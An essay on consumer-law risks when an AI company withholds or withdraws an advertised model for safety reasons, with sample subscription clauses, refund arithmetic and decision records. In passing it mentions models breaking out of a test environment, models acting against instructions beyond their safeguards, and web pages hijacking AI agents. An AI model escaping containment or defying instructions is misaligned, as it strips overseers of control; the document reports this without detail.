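A company's promise to hold back dangerous models is also a claim about its products. Suppose its website says, "We will not release a model that can help make biological weapons until outside experts have approved its safeguards." A parent chooses the company's $20-a-month plan over a rival's $15 plan because of this promise. The company then releases Model B without the approval and leaves the promise online. Many subscribers wanted Model B, but the parent has paid an extra $5 a month for caution that the company did not exercise.

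The promise may have been honest when the company made it, but it becomes misleading once the company decides to release the model anyway and keeps selling plans with the promise still on display. This is much like leaving a launch date on a sales page after the launch has been cancelled.

*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, by the American law firm Kelley Drye, made a similar argument about the safety commitments that AI companies gave the White House in 2023. The FTC has long challenged companies that claimed to follow voluntary rules and did not. It also looks at the overall impression on consumers, so vague wording may not protect a company. In a comparable privacy case, Facebook settled FTC charges in 2011 that it had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly let others see it.

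Article 6 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive explicitly covers traders that break a code of conduct they claim to follow. Doing so can mislead consumers if the commitment is "firm and is capable of being verified". A promise to obtain outside approval before release meets that standard, unlike a general statement such as "we take safety seriously". A company's own framework may not count as a code of conduct, but the article's general ban on false information would still apply.

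SB 53 also bans large developers from making materially false statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Only the Attorney General can enforce this ban, which suits the problem well because subscribers would struggle to show that they relied on a framework hardly any of them read. Florida's case avoids part of this difficulty because it concerns advertising. According to EPIC (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings.

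If courts accept this argument, companies that make strong safety promises will face more legal risk from a reckless release than companies that promise nothing. That could tempt a company to make its framework vaguer. SB 53 limits the temptation slightly by requiring a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

### A promised model that the safety framework forbids

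Can a company be required to release a model it has advertised if its own safety framework forbids the release? Suppose a company sells a $300 annual plan with the words "Model B from 1 June". Its framework forbids releasing any model that can attack power stations until outside testers have tried and failed to break the safeguards. On 20 May the testers break Model B's safeguards. By then 50,000 people have bought the plan because of the promise, and without Model B the plan is worth $220.

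| Response | Effect on customers | Effect on the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Release Model B on 1 June | They get what they paid for, except those who relied on the safety promise | The company breaks it |
| Release a weaker model under the same name | The company misleads them about what they have | The company keeps it, if the weaker model is safe |
| Withhold Model B and keep advertising it | The company misleads every new buyer | The company keeps it |
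| Rewrite the framework, then release | They get Model B, but the old safety promise may have misled some of them | The company keeps the new version and must justify the change publicly |
| Withhold Model B, correct the page and refund | They get compensation and new buyers know the truth | The company keeps it |

Only the last response respects both the customers and the original framework. The framework forbids only the release of Model B, and the company can correct buyers' false beliefs, as advertising law requires, without releasing it. Contract law may require the company to supply Model B, but if it didn't, a court would normally award money.

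The refund should go to everyone who bought because of the promise. Refunding the difference in value, at $80 each, would come to $4 million. If all of those customers left and got the full price back, the total would be $15 million.

The penalties in SB 53 alone would not make withholding Model B cheaper than releasing it. Releasing it might cost the company $1 million for breaking its framework and another $1 million for falsely stating that it had complied, which together is half the smaller refund of $4 million. A California Assembly analysis of the bill records that legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At the original maximum, a single violation could have cost more than that refund. The stronger financial reason to withhold Model B is what the company might owe if someone used it to shut down a power station.

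OpenAI's directors may not be free to make that comparison. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure, they required its directors to consider only its mission in decisions about safety and security, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) explains. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On a natural reading, this requirement bars the directors from releasing a dangerous model to avoid paying refunds.

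Even if the company withheld Model B and refunded customers, it could still be liable for what it did before 20 May. It advertised an unconditional date although its own framework made the release conditional, so a regulator could argue that the page was misleading from the start. In Australia, the company might also have breached its duty to supply on time what customers had paid for. A court could fine it, but the safety reason, the corrected page and the prompt refunds should reduce the penalty.

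## Drafting release terms that keep room for safety decisions

The company in that example could have avoided most of its legal risk by advertising "Model B from 1 June, if outside testers cannot break its safeguards". Such a condition belongs on the sales page. The contract can cover details such as how much notice customers get and who receives a refund, but those terms protect the company only if the customer has agreed to the contract.

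### When online terms bind a customer

In May 2026 Austin Skaggs, a Californian, sued xAI for allegedly passing private Grok queries to third parties. xAI asked the court to move the case to Texas, where its terms required customers to sue. In Skaggs v. X.AI, decided on 13 August, Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused because xAI had not given Skaggs clear enough notice that any terms applied.

xAI relied on two screens, which PPC Land describes in detail. The sign-up screen had four buttons, followed by the line "Already have an account? Sign in". At the bottom of the black page, after an empty space, grey text stated that anyone who continued agreed to the terms. Freeman reasoned that new users would stop reading at a line meant for existing ones. On the chat screen, the box for typing questions was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the very bottom, with links that weren't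 underlined. Freeman accepted that someone who opens an optional account and uses it regularly should expect terms of some kind, but xAI still had to present them clearly.

The ruling was about where Skaggs could sue, but a variation clause in the same document would fail for the same reason. A paying subscriber could then argue that the order page was the whole contract, so the company had promised Model B and kept no right to remove it.

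Small differences in design can change whether a court enforces online terms. xAI won a similar dispute in New York in June 2026, in which the plaintiff admitted having seen the terms. Fisher Phillips' *Recent Court Wins Show How Well-Built Website Terms Can Defeat Class Actions* describes a banner on NVIDIA's website, with an underlined green link above the buttons, that a court found adequate. But in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC*, Judge Nelson (2025) upheld a refusal to enforce the arbitration clause of a question-and-answer website whose terms enrolled paying customers in a monthly subscription.

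The simplest solution is a box that customers must tick before they pay:

> ☐ I agree to the Terms of Service. They allow the company to delay, restrict or withdraw a model for the safety reasons in clause 2.

American courts would probably enforce the terms even without the second sentence. That sentence matters more in Britain, where the CMA's *Unfair contract terms* (2026) advises companies to flag important or surprising terms instead of leaving them in a long document.

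Companies also need to give notice when they later change their terms. In Trimble v. Entrata, decided two days before Skaggs, tenants using a rent-payment website had ticked a box accepting terms that bound them to whatever version was online when they visited. A federal appeals court held that the company's promise to arbitrate was illusory because the company could rewrite it without telling anyone. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, calls a clause allowing changes without actual notice "a toxic provision for the entire TOS". Amazon's new conditions of use, which brought back mandatory arbitration on 14 August 2026, treat continued use as acceptance, so customers may challenge them too.

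### Describing the plan

The six clauses below are for a plan that costs $20 a month or $240 a year and includes Models A and B. Without Model B, the plan would be worth $8 a month less. The clauses are illustrations, and no court has tested them.

If the order page simply lists Model B, the company breaks its promise whenever Model B is unavailable. To avoid this, it might write, "Your plan gives you access to a changing range of our models." A consumer lawyer would object that this lets the company decide what it is selling after it has taken the money. The CMA considers this kind of right likely to be unfair, especially if the wording is broad.

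A "changing range" clause may also cover less than the company hopes. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that in the Munich case about advertisements on Prime Video, Amazon's terms let it change which films and series it offered, but not whether they came with advertisements. By analogy, a court might let an AI company replace one advanced model with another, but not remove every advanced model from a plan sold as providing access to them.

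The company's safety team would have the opposite concern. If the page lists Model B without mentioning its safeguards, every filter looks like a failure to supply what the company described. The clause should therefore refer to both the models and their limits:

> **1.** Your plan includes the models listed on your order page, with the limits described there. We may add models at any time. We may restrict or remove a listed model only for a reason given in these terms. Your plan does not include models we are testing, keep for our own staff or supply only to selected organisations.

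The company would need another clause for retiring outdated models, since safety is seldom the reason for that.

### Listing the safety reasons

A term such as "We may delay, restrict or withdraw a model for safety reasons" at least states a reason, as article 19 of the Digital Content Directive requires. But a consumer lawyer would ask what it rules out, since a company could call it a safety problem when a model embarrasses its owners. The CMA judges a term by the effect it could have, whatever the company intended, and doubts that adding "reasonable" will make a vague term fair.

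The CMA also prefers reasons connected to outside events, such as a change in the law, over a company's commercial decisions. A failed safety test isn't a commercial decision, but it isn't an outside event either, because the company may run the test and choose the pass mark itself. The CMA gives one example of an acceptable change to digital content, which is a proportionate response to a genuine security threat to the customer's own content or device. This would cover a change made because a flaw let malicious web pages take over customers' AI agents. It doesn't clearly cover one made because a model helps users attack power stations, since the victims are other people. The company would have to argue that the change was a "necessity", which the CMA also accepts.

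A safety team would object to any closed list, because the next danger may not be on it. Few companies would have thought to list a model breaking out of its test environment before OpenAI's models did so. The company can deal with this by listing the kinds of harm and leaving open how a model might cause them:

> **2.** We may delay, restrict or withdraw a model if:
> - (a) a law or public authority requires it;
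> - (b) we have written evidence that the model could contribute to death, serious injury, major property damage or a serious attack on computer systems;
> - (c) we have written evidence that the model acts against its instructions in ways that its safeguards do not control; or
> - (d) a flaw in the model puts customers' data or devices at risk.
>
> We will restrict the model no more than the evidence reasonably requires, and will review the restriction every 30 days. We will not use this clause to save money or computing capacity, or to sell you a more expensive plan.

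A consumer lawyer might prefer a duty to choose the least restrictive measure, but the safety team may have only an hour to decide and can't test every alternative. The clause's last sentence is meant to address the consumer lawyer's concerns. A company that was also short of servers could still rely on the clause if the safety evidence alone justified its decision.

### Notice and urgent cases

Thirty days' notice is reasonable for many changes, but giving it before restricting access to a dangerous model leaves attackers a month to misuse the model. A detailed explanation could also show them what to try. But if the company writes only "30 days' notice, except in urgent cases", a consumer lawyer will expect it to call every case urgent.

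Telecoms companies can be required to give notice of a change even when the law forces them to make it. Under the EU's Electronic Communications Code of 2018, phone and internet providers must give customers a month's notice of contract changes. Customers can then leave free of charge, unless the law directly imposed the change. OpenAI similarly promises to email business customers if an update materially reduces what its services can do.

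The CMA would allow a company to end a contract without advance notice only where "absolutely necessary", and would still expect it to tell the customer promptly. The same standard makes sense for withdrawing a model:

> **3.** We will email you at least 30 days before we withdraw a model or significantly restrict it. If waiting would break the law or leave people exposed to a serious risk described in clause 2, we may act immediately. We will then email you within 24 hours to explain which model is affected, which reason applies, what you can use instead and how to leave. We may omit details that would help someone cause harm.

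The word "significantly" lets the safety team make small changes to its filters without emailing every customer. The exception for urgent cases could still fail under article 19 in the EU. The company can reduce that risk by compensating customers from the first day they lose access to the model.

The EU's rules on product recalls, written mainly for physical goods, are useful for wording the email. They require companies to avoid terms that make a danger sound smaller, such as "voluntary" and "precautionary". "Testers used Model B to write working attacks" is better than "We have paused Model B out of an abundance of caution".

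### The fallback model

A clause promising "a suitable alternative" if Model B is unavailable lets the company choose a much weaker model, and perhaps not tell the customer. In the CMA's view, customers are entitled to what the company described, not just something of a similar standard. But one of the CMA's sample clauses lets a car seller offer a comparable vehicle if the specification changes, provided the buyer can refuse it and cancel without penalty. An AI company could similarly name the replacement model in advance and let the customer refuse it.

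Naming only one replacement would worry the safety team, because both models might have the same flaw. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model and went offline together in June 2026. The clause should therefore name a second fallback, preferably one with a different underlying model:

> **4.** If a safeguard stops Model B from answering you, Model A will answer and we will label its answer. You can choose to receive a refusal instead. If we withdraw Model B, we will replace it with Model A, or with Model C if Model A has the same problem. Using a replacement does not reduce your rights under clauses 5 and 6.

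The EU's 2004 regulation on air passengers' rights is a precedent for providing a replacement and a refund together. It required an airline that moved someone to a lower class to repay 30%, 50% or 75% of the ticket price, depending on the flight. Passengers didn't have to prove what the better seat was worth. An AI company could similarly list a daily credit on the order page. For Model B, the credit would be about 27 cents, or $8 divided by 30.

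### Leaving and refunds

The CMA considers a power to change the product at will unlikely to be fair even if customers can get a refund, because they shouldn't have to choose between the wrong product and none. According to MTR Legal, the Düsseldorf court similarly held that a right to cancel did not make up for vague wording in Amazon's clause on Prime fees. A right to cancel therefore can't replace the list of reasons in clause 2.

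Customers still need that right, particularly if they have paid in advance. A term saying "You may cancel and request a refund" would not satisfy a consumer lawyer, because the company could refuse the request and customers who stay would get nothing. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, requires the company to pay refunds within 14 days, normally by the customer's original payment method and without a fee. To stop a customer from cancelling over a fault, the company must also prove that the fault was minor.

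The safety team would worry most that the prospect of a large refund bill could delay withdrawing a model. No contract wording can prevent this, but the company could set aside money for refunds at launch and keep the refund estimates from the people who judge whether the model is safe.

> **5.** If we withdraw a model or significantly restrict it, you may leave within 30 days of our email or of the change, whichever is later. We will refund your fee for the unused period within 14 days, to your original payment method. If you stay, we will automatically credit you the amount shown on your order page for each day without the model. You keep any greater rights that the law gives you.

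A toxicologist whose questions nearly all go to Model A could leave under this clause, but would get no credit if they stayed, because Model B would still be available for other questions. The company could add a credit for customers whose requests it blocks unusually often, though that would also reward people who keep trying to get around the filter.

### Annual plans and headline models

Annual subscribers have more money at stake than monthly ones. The CMA notes that people who sign up for a fixed period will usually expect the terms to stay the same throughout. Clause 5 might not protect annual subscribers well enough, because someone who expects Model B to return may let the 30 days pass and then be unable to leave.

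A consumer lawyer might ask for a guarantee of 12 months' access. A safety team could not accept that, because it would promise customers the model whatever later tests found. The company can instead guarantee a way out for as long as the model is missing. To spare customers from having to prove why they bought the plan, the clause can identify the main attraction from the company's own advertising:

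> **6.** A headline model is one we name in the plan's title, beside its price or in an advertisement for the plan. If you have prepaid for more than a month and a headline model is unavailable for 14 days in a row, you may leave at any time until it returns. We will refund the unused period and pay any credit due under clause 5. We will not renew your annual plan while a headline model is unavailable unless you ask us to.

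Suppose a customer pays $240 on 1 January, the company withdraws Model B on 1 April, and the customer leaves on 1 July. Clause 6 provides $120 for the remaining six months and $24 for the three months without Model B, a total of $144. Under clause 5 alone, the customer would have missed the deadline for leaving and could only keep collecting $8 a month.

Some companies might try to avoid these duties by calling Model B a "beta" or "preview". Beta terms typically offer software as is and let the provider end access at any time. That is reasonable for a free extra, but if "Model B Preview" is the main selling point of an annual plan, Model B would still be a headline model under clause 6 because it is what attracted the customer.

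### Marketing claims and corrections

Most customers will see the sales page and never read the terms, so the company should put each qualification beside the claim it limits.

| Risky claim | Safer claim |
|---|---|
| "Our most advanced models" | "Models A and B, the most advanced models we sell to individuals" |
| "Be first to get new models" | "Get new models before our other individual plans, if we release them to individuals" |
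| "100 messages a week with Model B" | "Up to 100 messages a week with Model B. Model A answers most questions about hacking and virology" |
| "Model B from 1 June" | "We plan to release Model B in June, if outside testers cannot break its safeguards" |

A company has to be honest when it attaches a condition to a release date. If testers have already broken the safeguards and nobody has a fix, "we plan to release Model B in June" is misleading even with the condition attached. The safety team should approve any date before the marketing department publishes it.

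When customers pay because of a planned release, the company should also say what happens if the release doesn't go ahead. It could promise that if Model B isn't out by 31 July, anyone who bought an annual plan after the announcement will get a full refund. Buyers of unfinished flats often have a similar right if the flat isn't ready by a set date, which British lawyers call the long-stop date.

If the plan changes, the company should correct the checkout page first, because that is where people pay, and then its advertisements, help articles and app-store listings. One person should keep a list of every place the date appears and have the authority to make all these changes.

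Under the Digital Content Directive, a correction counts only if the company makes it in the same way as the original statement, or in a comparable way. If the chief executive announced Model B in a video, editing a help article won't be enough. The company should also email everyone who bought after the announcement. Schmitz-Berndt reports that in the Prime Video case, the Munich court ordered Amazon to send corrective letters to affected customers.

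The company should stop selling annual plans and upgrades that depend on Model B as soon as it seriously doubts the release date. It can keep selling a plan with Model A at a price that reflects Model A alone. Attackers would learn very little about a possible flaw from the pause or the removed date, because companies postpone launches for many reasons. If the company sells 1,000 annual plans a day at $240, each day's delay in pausing sales could add $240,000 in refunds. If the doubts prove unfounded, most customers who would have bought during the pause can still buy a few days later.

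### The record of reasons

The company has to be able to prove that it followed its own terms. In the EU it must show that the service conformed to the contract, and in Australia that a disputed clause was reasonably necessary. Staff should therefore write down each decision to withhold a model when they make it. An entry might look like this:

| Question | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| What did the company decide? | At 15:10 on 4 May, to withdraw Model B from all individual plans |
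| What was the evidence? | Outside testers obtained working attack code in 9 of 60 attempts. The limit is 1 in 60 |
| Which reason in the terms applies? | Clause 2(b) |
| What else did the company consider? | A stricter filter, but testers still succeeded in 5 of 60 attempts |
| Why did customers get no advance notice? | The testers' method had appeared on a public forum |
| Did cost, capacity or competition come up? | Yes. Servers were 92% full. The safety lead would have withdrawn the model anyway |
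| What had the company told customers? | Saved copies of the plan page, the checkout page and recent emails |
| When will it review the decision? | On 18 May. It will restore Model B if no more than 1 of 60 attempts succeeds |

A consumer lawyer would call such a record self-serving. The company can make it more convincing by attaching the original test results and noting any disagreement among staff. The company should also record cases where it kept a model on sale. If it withdrew Model B after 9 of 60 attacks succeeded, a regulator would want to know why it kept selling a more profitable model after 11 of 60 succeeded.

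Safety staff may reasonably fear that frank notes could help someone sue the company, because American legal privilege protects requests for legal advice but not the underlying facts or test results. But a company with no notes would struggle to show why it acted. It can keep its lawyers' advice in a separate document and have the people who ran the tests write the technical record.

The National Law Review also advises businesses to keep records of each version of their sign-up and checkout screens. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) describes Hoover v. Cleo AI, a May 2026 case in which a federal court in Pennsylvania held some users to terms they had accepted on an updated screen, but not a user who had seen only an earlier one. A company that can't show which screen a subscriber saw may be unable to rely on any of its terms.

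### What drafting cannot do

Good terms do not cure a misleading advertisement. The court did not dismiss Kahn v. Anthropic even though Anthropic explained its usage limits two hyperlinks away from the sales page. Clause 1 would help a company no more than that explanation helped Anthropic if the company's sales page promised "every model we make".

Terms also can't reduce customers' mandatory rights in advance. Under article 22 of the Digital Content Directive, a clause that does so does not bind them. Customers can agree to different arrangements once the company has told them about a particular change. The company could offer three free months in April to customers who accept the loss of Model B, but it could not impose that exchange in the contract they signed in January.

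Mandatory rights can also entitle a customer to a larger refund than the contract provides. If an EU court decided that clause 2 did not justify the withdrawal of Model B, the customer who left on 1 July could claim $180 instead of $144, because the refund would include the full price of the three months without Model B.

A term that gives a company open-ended discretion is risky even if the company uses it sensibly. In a clause written for people who build GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI reserves the right to remove GPTs "at any time for any reason without notice". If OpenAI used similar wording for models in a consumer plan, applying it with restraint would not make the term fair in the CMA's view. The CMA can fine companies for using unfair terms and has already opened investigations under its new powers, according to Freshfields.

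American companies have less legal reason to adopt the six clauses, because US courts usually enforce broader ones. Narrower terms also create promises that customers and regulators can enforce, as happened to Telstra, Optus and TPG when they neglected the speed checks they had promised. A company that promises an email within 24 hours needs staff available on weekends to send it.
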